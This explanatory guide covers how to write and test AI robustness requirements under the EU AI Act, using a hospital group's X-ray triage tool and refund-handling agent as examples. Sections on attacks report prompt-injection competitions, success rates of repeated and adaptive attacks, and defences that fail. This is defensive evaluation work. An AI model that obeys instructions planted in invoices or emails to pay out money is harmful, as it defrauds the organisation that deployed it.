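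The ALARP test applies to each measure separately, and an organisation cannot avoid it by saying it is short of money. At its actual price of €200,000, the X-ray fix costs less than the harm it prevents, so the group should buy it even though the other fixes are better value. The legal test covers only health and safety, but if the group chose to apply it to all four failures, every fix would pass. Together the fixes cost €350,000 and prevent €810,000 of harm, so the original budget was €150,000 too small.

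## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

Before the hospital group pays for the X-ray fix, it has to define what the fix must achieve in terms that both it and the vendor can test. If the contract required only an "appropriate level" of robustness, as Article 15 of the AI Act does, the two sides might be unable to settle whether the tool had reached it.

### The parts of a claim

A usable claim has six parts. The CV-screening tool, whose ranking depends on the file format, makes a short example:

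- The system boundary determines which components the claim covers. For the CV tool, it runs from the upload page to the ranked list, so it includes the software that extracts text from a PDF.
- The performance measure is whatever has to stay stable, in this case each applicant's place in the ranking.
- The changes are the things the tool has to withstand. Here, the same CV might arrive as a PDF, a Word file or a scanned page.
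- The severity limits the size of each change. The claim might cover scans down to 150 dots per inch.
- The tolerance is how far the measure may move, such as one place in a list of thirty.
- The exclusions are changes that the claim leaves out, each with a reason. The group could exclude handwritten CVs because the upload page rejects them and a recruiter reads them instead.

Owotogbe and colleagues give three examples of acceptance criteria, which determine whether a result passes: a minimum accuracy, a maximum change in the output and a maximum probability of error. A maximum change in the output suits the CV tool because testers can compare the rankings before and after a change of format, even though nobody knows the correct ranking of thirty applicants. But a tool that ranked applicants alphabetically would also pass, so the requirement must also include an ordinary test of the output's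 quality.

### Which changes matter

The list of changes is the hardest part to write because more could always be added. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a system's use, data and model should determine which changes to include.

A system's use includes its task and its surroundings. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but much less so for an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus will spread. For a system that reads CT scans, the relevant changes include differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose.

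The type of data determines what a change looks like. Images can be noisy or blurred, while text can contain typing errors, substituted words or unfamiliar styles. Some model designs are also more sensitive to changes than others. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network, tends to improve accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

Tamponi and colleagues' comparison of two disease detectors shows how much robustness tests can differ. The kidney-cancer team tested its network against attacks, while the tuberculosis team tested its own on patients from another country. Both networks have the same basic design, and both teams measured the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. Tamponi and colleagues consider both tests reasonable, since somebody might plausibly tamper with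 digital tissue slides, whereas a chest X-ray model is likely to be used on new populations.

The comparison illustrates their argument but does not prove it, because researchers also choose tests according to what interests them. The kidney-cancer team trained its network on one archive and tested it on images from Aachen, so its data also contained a change of source. A hospital buying the detector would probably want to know about both problems. The three factors are therefore better for finding changes that belong on the list than for justifying leaving one off.

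### Two complete claims

For the X-ray triage tool and the customer-service agent, the hospital group might write the following claims:

| Part | X-ray triage tool (Tier 4) | Customer-service agent (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The current version of the tool, the hospital network and the image-conversion software, from the scanner to the radiologists' queue | The current version of the language model, its instructions and filters, the refund function and the payment system's limits |
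| Measure | The share of collapsed lungs that reach the urgent queue within five minutes, and the share of other scans that wrongly do | The share of simulated attackers who obtain an unauthorised refund, and the share of honest requests that the agent settles correctly |
| Changes | Fixed and portable scanners of every model the group owns or has ordered; patients standing, sitting or lying down; tilted images; unusual exposure | Instructions typed into the chat or hidden in bank transfers, emails and uploaded invoices |
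| Severity | Up to 10 degrees of tilt and 30% more or less exposure than normal, with any two changes at once | Attackers who know what the agent can do, cannot see its instructions and make up to 50 attempts each |
| Tolerance | In every condition, at least 93% of collapsed lungs and at most 8% of other scans reach the urgent queue | At most 5% of attackers get any money, none gets more than €100 in total, and the agent settles at least 95% of honest requests correctly |
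| Exclusions | Children, because the vendor did not design the tool for them and their scans go straight to a radiologist; altered images, because only the hospital's scanners can send images to the tool | Attackers who control an employee's account, because access controls deal with them; misleading messages that move no money, because a separate claim covers them |

Each claim needs a second measure, because a system can score perfectly on the first and still be useless. A triage tool that marked every scan as urgent would catch every collapsed lung, and an agent that refused every refund would prevent all refund fraud.

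The words "in every condition" also matter. Suppose the X-ray tool catches 95% of collapsed lungs on fixed scanners and 80% on portable ones, and a tenth of the patients with a collapsed lung are scanned on portable machines. The average is 93.5%, which looks like a pass. But hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so the average would hide the failures that could do the most harm.

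The tool in the earlier example caught 95% of collapsed lungs on fixed scanners and 91% on portable ones, so it does not meet this claim. The vendor could improve the tool, or the group could use it only on fixed scanners and have radiologists read the portable images in the order they arrive. The group could also lower the tolerance to 91%, but that would be fitting the requirement to the result.

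An exclusion needs a safeguard that works in practice. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the analysis of risks, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. A line in the manual ruling out portable scanners would therefore be a poor exclusion if night staff were likely to use the tool with them anyway. The software should reject those images or send them to a person.

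Testers can measure the strength of image noise, but for the agent, the severity of a change depends on the attacker's knowledge, access and patience. A threat model sets out the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Without one, a vendor could test the agent only against an attacker who stops after one attempt.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). To keep that chance at 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so the claim is about successful attackers instead of successful attempts.

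The claim is much easier to meet because the agent's boundary includes the payment system, where a fixed limit can stop losses above €100 even when the language model follows the attacker's instructions. If 1,600 people attacked the agent in a year and 5% succeeded, they would take at most €8,000 in total. If the claim covered only the model, the model would have to resist nearly every attack to give the same protection. The group should still record how often the model follows attackers' instructions, because otherwise it would not notice if the payment limit were its only protection.

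### How the tier changes the claim

A higher tier widens the range of changes and tightens the tolerance. The hospital group might adopt this policy:

| Tier | Changes the claim must cover | Largest drop from normal performance | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes that staff have already seen | 10 points on average | The system's owner decides |
| 2 | Also planned changes, such as new equipment | 5 points on average | The owner gives a written reason |
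| 3 | Also foreseeable misuse and attacks by outsiders | 3 points in every condition | Each excluded case also needs a safeguard |
| 4 | Also rare conditions and pairs of changes | 2 points in every condition | A director who does not own the system must also approve them |

For attacks, a limit on the share of attackers who succeed makes more sense than a limit on the drop in performance. The group could set this limit at 5% in Tier 3 and 1% in Tier 4.

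The same product can pass in one tier and fail in another. The X-ray tool is in Tier 4, so its detection rate of 91% on portable scanners stops the group from using it. In Tier 2, that rate would not stop them, because the tool would only need to average 90%.

Percentage points can be misleading, though, because the same two-point drop can mean very different increases in missed cases. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 93%, the tool misses 40% more collapsed lungs. If it falls from 99.5% to 97.5%, the tool misses five times as many. In the top tiers, the group should therefore express the tolerance as a number of patients. If it sees 400 collapsed lungs a year, a rate of 95% means 20 misses and a rate of 93% means 28. A board can discuss whether eight more delayed patients a year are acceptable and set a stricter limit if they are not.

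### A few general standards or many specific ones

The group had to invent all these numbers, and the vendor of another triage tool might choose quite different ones. Technical standards could reduce this freedom, but experts disagree about how specific they should be.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) gives the views of experts at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They want a small number of general standards to contain the core requirements for all high-risk systems, with additions for particular sectors or technologies where necessary. They doubt that standards can prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, so they think standards should explain how a provider chooses measures that suit its system's use and risks, and under what conditions it should test. They also worry that a long list of abstract requirements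 would be counterproductive.

Tamponi and colleagues object that the JRC wants standards to be both general and precise enough to apply to a specific product, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular fields and asks for at least a range of technical options. They propose general standards that set out common terms and principles, supplemented by standards for each field that list the relevant changes, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good methods, to which providers could suggest additions.

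Both sides would leave the provider to choose its measures, and they differ mainly over who writes the list of changes. Under a purely general standard, the vendor of an X-ray tool could follow every step of the procedure and still list only the scanners on which its tool does well. A radiology standard that named portable scanners would prevent this. The American rule for software that prioritises radiological images already requires results broken down by how staff acquired the images, so such a list is feasible for a narrow type of product.

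The JRC's position is more convincing on timing. Europe has not yet finished one general standard on robustness, so it is unlikely to produce dozens of specific ones before the high-risk rules apply. It would make sense to finish the general standard first and then add lists of changes for the products that could do the most harm.

### Methods in ISO/IEC 24029

The international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, covers neural networks. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that surveys methods. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it distinguishes three kinds.

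Statistical methods compare a system's performance on changed inputs with its performance on a reference set. The group could run the X-ray tool on ordinary images and then on tilted copies, and count the collapsed lungs it detects each time. This fits the claim in the table well, but the result is an estimate that holds only for conditions like those in the test.

Formal methods prove mathematically that an output cannot change within a defined range of inputs. A vendor might prove that no brightness adjustment of up to 2% can move a particular scan out of the urgent queue. The proof covers every adjustment in that range, including those nobody tested. However, these methods depend on restrictive assumptions, and nobody can write an exact formula for everything that changes when a hospital buys a new scanner.

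Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Radiologists could work with the tool for two weeks and report odd rankings, or security testers could try to trick the agent. People can notice problems that no one thought to put in the claim, but a second group of testers may well reach a different result.

The hospital group would therefore use statistical methods to test most of the claim about the X-ray system and skilled attackers to test much of the claim about the agent. Formal methods would be most useful for small components with precise rules, such as the code that enforces the €100 limit, although this series does not cover ordinary code.

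Part 2 of the series covers formal methods. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, provides a methodology for using statistical methods, and Germany's standards body DIN lists a draft of it from February 2026. The group could not use any of the three parts to establish that 93% is enough.

Tamponi and colleagues also criticise Part 1 for defining robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No product could meet that definition taken literally, so a provider that cites the report still has to specify the circumstances.

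### What the European drafts add

The European draft standard on risk management from May 2026, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A vendor that followed it would have to justify a robustness figure such as 93%, but a competitor could justify 90% for a similar product. The draft also has clauses on test plans and on testing under real-world conditions.

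The cybersecurity draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports the part of Article 15 on deliberate attacks. It covers adversarial testing, including the choice of relevant attacks and the assumptions about what the attacker knows, and has a separate clause on acceptance criteria. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, and the agent's claim includes both. The AI Act doesn't class the agent as high-risk, but the draft can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk, so the group could use it as a checklist.

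The same draft accepts that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences change quickly, but it means much depends on how critically someone reads the justification.

### The missing robustness standard

Neither draft substitutes for a standard on robustness itself. Robustness was originally going to share a standard with accuracy, prEN 18229-2. DIN lists May 2025 as the start of that joint project, and the Serbian standards body, ISS, records that a comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026.

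The topics have since moved to separate parts. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization*, a Luxembourg government overview from Portail Qualité, assigned 18229-2 to transparency and did not list robustness among the major standards under development. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is Part 5, prEN 18229-5. DIN still shows the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency, so anyone who looks up the old number can easily end up with the wrong document.

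DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for Part 5 gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. In late August the page listed no draft, so the latest stage on record is registration, and the project has not reached public consultation. The drafters may be able to reuse text from the joint project, so they did not necessarily start from nothing in August.

CEN and CENELEC had hoped to finish the key AI standards by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced in October 2025 that a small group would complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also planned to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation, called the enquiry, went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition might not last long.

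The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives an idea of how long the remaining steps take. In October 2025, its enquiry was weeks away. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Getting from enquiry to legal effect therefore took a little under a year. At the same pace, the robustness enquiry would have to open by about the start of 2027 for that standard to be ready by 2 December 2027, when the rules start to apply to the CV-screening tool.

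EN 18286 is the only one of these standards that gives providers a presumption of compliance, and it covers how a company organises its work. A vendor could have excellent procedures for approving and recording tests and still sell a triage tool that fails on portable scanners.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can show compliance with Article 15 in other ways. It can write down its claims, explain how it derived each tolerance from the risk, and keep the test results in its technical documentation. It can cite ISO/IEC 24029 and the European drafts to argue that its methods match the state of the art. The draft on risk management defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which does not have to include experimental research. A provider can also use the robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, meant to help until the harmonised standards arrive.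 The guide is not binding, and a regulator could still find a provider's tolerance too generous.

### Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

Test results need to be checked in a robustness audit, where an auditor judges whether the available evidence supports a claim. If the vendor reports that the X-ray tool caught 94% of collapsed lungs, the auditor checks which scanners the vendor used and whether it tested the current version.

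How much an auditor can check depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as code, documents and the developer's own test results. A hospital that buys a product usually has only black-box access, so it should ask for the vendor's test records in the contract. Without them, it could test the agent with its own attacks but would not learn which attacks had already succeeded in the vendor's tests.

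Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what any method for such audits should include. They searched the research literature, kept 74 of 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from those 74. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. In 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, the practitioner agreed or strongly agreed. The researchers classified 41 of the requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

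The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers. Nobody has rated it, but it matters a great deal to the hospital group. If the supplier of the agent's language model replaced the model, the group's evidence would describe a system it no longer used. This is why both claims in the table apply only to the current version.

High agreement is fairly weak evidence that the requirements work. Most people will approve of a sensible requirement in a questionnaire, especially if they don't have to pay for it. Owotogbe and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. Until somebody does, the group can use the list to look for gaps in an auditor's plan, but it cannot assume that an audit that meets all 44 would find a fragile system.

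## Deciding how much testing each risk tier needs

An auditor can judge only the evidence somebody has collected, and collecting it takes time and money. The hospital group has to decide how many cases to run, which kinds of test to pay for and when to stop. It can use statistics to answer these questions fairly precisely for accidental failures, but much less precisely for attacks.

### How many tests without a failure are enough

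Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
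| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For small p, n is roughly 3/p, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the particular system. A system exactly at the limit will pass about one test in 20. A vendor can exploit this by drawing a fresh sample and retesting whenever its system fails. Over 14 tests, a system exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once, so the contract should fix the number of tests in advance and require the vendor to report every attempt.

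A good system can also fail the test. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 inputs, a system that fails once in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore bases the number of tests on the risks of both approving a bad system and rejecting a good one. In practice, this means running more tests and tolerating a few failures. Allowing one failure, for example, raises the number of tests needed for the same limit to about 4,740.

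The group can't expect a perfect record from the X-ray triage tool, because its claim allows the tool to miss up to 7% of collapsed lungs. Suppose the tool's true detection rate is 95%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 93%, and to give the tool an 80% chance of passing, the group would need about 910 collapsed lungs in each condition. It sees 400 a year, and only about 40 of those patients are scanned on portable machines, so testing that condition alone would take about 23 years. Only a vendor with images from many hospitals can run a test this large, so the group should ask for this evidence before it signs the contract.

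### What the formula assumes

The tests must be independent. Suppose the vendor tests 3,000 images, ten from each of 300 patients. If the tool fails on one image, it will probably fail on others of the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5 between these images, the standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 545 independent images. The vendor can then rule out a failure rate of about one in 180, instead of one in 1,000.

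The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability result from one environment into a result for another. Many ready-made test collections don't reflect how often each condition occurs in real use. A tester can correct this by giving common conditions more weight, but weighting can't make up for a condition that has no test cases.

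The system also has to stay the same for earlier passes to count in full, because repairing a fault that the tests revealed may introduce a worse one. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose AI certificates that providers would have to renew after every material update. For a vendor that updates its model each month, a test that a computer can run overnight is much more useful than one that needs 20 radiologists.

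Finally, somebody has to recognise each failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If reviewers notice only four failures in five, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,744 tests instead of 2,995. The CV-screening tool is unusually easy to test in this respect, because a computer can save each CV in three formats and compare the rankings without anyone deciding which applicant is best.

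### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the opposite direction, by working out what a period without failures proves. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

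t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. The chance that it will last another million hours is about one in 1,000. An observer with strong prior confidence in the program would put the chance of lasting that long higher, but mostly because of that confidence. In this example, a 1,000-hour test supports a median life of a million hours only for somebody who already more or less believed in it.

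Engineers have tried several ways around this problem. One is to find and repair faults until the program is good enough, and extrapolate from the improvement so far. Progress keeps slowing, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

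Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. As with redundant neural networks, the versions help much less if they fail on the same inputs. To confirm that they fail independently, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

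A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If all n of a developer's products have succeeded, a standard formula gives the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%, which is far too low for a flight control system.

Measurement can still be useful despite these results. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testing takes far less time for systems that receive few inputs and can process each one quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the same target would take 1.3 years instead of a million years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where it is possible, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

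For the hospital group, the lowest failure rate that testing can practically show is probably between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million makes the customer-service agent accidentally pay out a large sum, the group would need three million test conversations, or three years of its normal traffic. The vendor would have replaced the model long before then. The payment system's fixed limit costs much less and protects against the same accident.

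### Why attacks need different reasoning

Accidental failures happen at some rate in ordinary use, but attackers choose their inputs. If one message in a billion always makes the agent pay, the group could test ordinary messages for years without seeing it, while an attacker has to find it only once. A clean record on ordinary messages is therefore almost no evidence of how the agent will handle attacks.

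A success rate measured with real attackers is more informative, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read, and most scenarios also required them to hide the attack from the user. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

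The researchers warn that these rates are not real-world frequencies. Participants could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their attack, which few real attackers can do. They also had only one turn with the agent, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. The rates also depend on who took part, and would probably have been lower for the same models if twice as many beginners had entered.

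The number of attempts matters even more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an attacker who combines known techniques as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Three sets of tests on older Claude models recorded the results of repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes five malicious tasks it tried against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The technology news site VentureBeat reports attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical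 interface without extra safeguards.

| Test reported by | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

In all these cases, repeating an attack helped less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some scenarios are easy and others very hard, so repetition mostly helps with those in between. An attacker who learned from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore make all 50 attempts that the agent's robustness claim covers.

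### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the defence may block only the attacks on the list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence and kept adjusting it based on the results. They used three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Two defences that work by making the user's instructions more prominent let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

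Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources to find out whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. Somebody who wants a €100 refund may give up much earlier. The result is therefore decisive evidence against a vendor's claim that its filter stops all attacks, but weaker evidence about the losses the hospital group should expect.

CAISI found a similar gap with a smaller effort. Its testers developed new attacks on one set of office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other settings, including banking, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

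Models have improved a lot since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The scenarios weren't a random sample, but even with 129 random, independent cases, the zero-failure formula would rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, so rarer successes would remain possible. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

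Even an adaptive attacker can miss a model's weaknesses if it was trained against other models. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested a new model on 85 recorded agent tasks, using an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models. The report therefore advises caution when comparing the new model with others. A low attack success rate could mean that the model is robust, or that the attacker had learned weaknesses the model doesn't share.

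A buyer with little money can reuse attacks developed by better-funded testers. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If the buyer can get such attacks from its vendor or a testing firm, it should start with them. A failure would show that the agent isn't ready, and the buyer could save its own testers for a version that passes.

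### What certified methods can prove

Certified methods include the formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029, which analyse the network itself. Levy and Perl note that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. They put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. The analysis also requires the model's weights, which a hospital rarely has.

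Randomized smoothing scales better. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, and p is above one half, no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R measures the total change across all pixels. The system can only estimate p from a sample, so certifying a larger R takes more copies. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and every copy gets the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, the certified R is 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000, an increase of about half for a hundred times the computation.

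The guarantee also covers only small changes to an image. An alteration of 0.95, spread evenly over a greyscale X-ray 224 pixels square, changes each pixel by about one brightness level out of 256. Tilting the image by ten degrees changes it far more. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work that extends the method to geometric changes such as rotation, and itself extends the method to models that generate text from images.

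Computation remains the main obstacle. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) says that sampling limits the use of smoothing on large models and datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image and can occasionally certify an image that is not robust. The method in *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast a network's output can change as the input changes. This gives certainty without sampling, and the researchers scaled it to models with billions of parameters. Size alone therefore no longer rules out a certificate, but the developer has to design the network for this method from the start.

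None of this helps much with the agent, because a certificate needs a precise limit on how far the input may change, and a stranger who uploads an invoice can write anything in it.

Levy and Perl would instead use a statistical method. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of changes, and testers would estimate the failure rate from random changes within that range. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. The method does not cover deliberate attacks. It also usually assumes that the model's scores follow a normal curve, so estimates for very rare failures depend on the tail of the curve, where there is hardly any data.

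The proposal's example, an automatic emergency brake, shows how quickly testing can become impractical. The limit is one failure in a billion hours, and the error is bounded with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires n = ln(100)/(2t²) samples to estimate a probability to within t at 99% confidence. With t at 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The proposal's division of labour is more useful, because a vendor that chooses its own pass mark can always choose one it has already reached.

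### What each kind of evidence costs

Corruption benchmarks add noise, blur or fog to existing test inputs. Distribution-shift tests use data from a different source, such as another hospital. A field trial runs the system on real cases, ideally at first in "shadow mode", where nobody acts on its results.

| Evidence | Main cost | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
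| Corruption benchmark | Computing time, since the original labels still apply | Performance under the listed changes at the listed strength | New equipment, new populations and attacks |
| Distribution-shift test | Collecting and labelling new data | Performance at the places and times that supplied the data | Places and times that did not |
| Adaptive red-teaming | Skilled people, or a strong automated attacker | These attackers failed with this much knowledge and effort | Better attackers, and methods that nobody has invented yet |
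| Certified bound | Heavy computation or a specially designed model | No change within the defined range alters the result, apart from a small statistical error in sampled certificates | Everything outside that range |
| Field trial | Months of staff time | The whole system works with real staff and equipment | Rare failures and conditions that did not occur |
| Independent audit | Fees and access to records | Somebody without a stake in the result has checked the evidence | Failures that none of the tests looked for |

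A field trial is often the weakest of these as a source of statistics. In six months of shadow mode, the X-ray tool would process about 200 cases of collapsed lung and might miss ten, a rate of 5%. The group could not rule out a true rate of 8%, which would contradict its claim. The trial is still useful because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the night shift's images arriving an hour late.

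### Evidence for each tier

The hospital group could require the following evidence:

| Tier | Evidence about accidental changes | Evidence about attacks, if strangers can supply inputs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor's results and 29 cases, covering changes that staff have already seen | The minimum protections are in place | The system's owner |
| 2 | 59 cases, including planned changes | A list of known attacks | A colleague who did not choose the system |
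| 3 | 99 cases in every condition | 59 adaptive attackers, none of whom succeeds | A team from another department |
| 4 | 149 cases in every condition and pair of conditions, and a trial in shadow mode | 299 adaptive attackers, none of whom succeeds | An outside auditor with access to the vendor's records |

The required numbers of cases come from the group's limits of 10, 5, 3 and 2 percentage points on how far performance may drop. Testers take cases that the system normally handles correctly, apply the change and count how many it now gets wrong. If it gets none of 149 cases wrong, testers can be 95% confident that the drop is below 2 points. The attacker numbers come from the same calculation, with limits of 5% and 1%. All these numbers are minimums that assume no failures, and allowing one failure raises 149 to 236.

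Tier 1 systems need little testing because their failures are minor and easy to reverse. For the meeting summariser, someone checks the notes from 29 meetings. In Tier 2, a failure can make a person lose money or an opportunity, so it is worth testing 30 more cases to find out whether next month's new equipment will cause problems.

Testing increases most at Tier 3. Reporting results for every condition multiplies the number of test cases, but the averages that are good enough in lower tiers could hide a group of people whom the system fails badly. Human attackers also add to the cost. If 59 testers each spend half a day on the agent at €800 a day, the bill is €23,600, about a tenth of the €240,000 that the group expects to lose each year to planted instructions. The test could also show that the €60,000 filter doesn't work. Automated attackers are cheaper, but 59 runs of the same program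 don't count as 59 independent attackers, so the group should use several programs and at least a few people.

Tier 4 adds the trial and the outside auditor because a mistake could kill somebody, and because the vendor and the group both want the tool to pass. The zero-failure rule becomes a problem in this tier. Suppose the X-ray tool fails on only one image in 500 in each condition. It has a 74% chance of passing 149 tests in one condition, but only a 0.3% chance of passing in all 20 conditions. If the group instead tests about 525 images per condition and allows up to five failures, the limit stays at 2 points, and the tool has about a 98% chance of passing everything. That takes 10,500 images, which is practical when a computer can tilt or darken existing ones.

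But it can't turn an image from a fixed scanner into one from a portable scanner, and no hospital should X-ray patients twice just to test software. For those conditions, the group needs the 910 collapsed-lung cases from the vendor. If the vendor can't supply them, the group should use the tool only on fixed scanners.

### Signs that the testing is in the wrong place

The clearest sign is a large benchmark that omits the riskiest condition. Suppose the vendor has tested the X-ray tool on 10,000 images of collapsed lungs from fixed scanners and found a detection rate of 95%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points. Another 30,000 such images would reduce the margin to 0.2 points. But if one patient in ten has a portable scan and the vendor has tested none of those, the overall rate could be from 85.5% to 95.5%. Testing 100 portable scans of collapsed lungs would narrow that range to a little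 over one point.

Tests of AI agents can have the same gap. VentureBeat reports that attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases in a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A company that tested only the coding environment, however thoroughly, could have missed the agent's main weakness. The group should therefore compare the list of tested conditions with its list of possible failures before looking at any scores.

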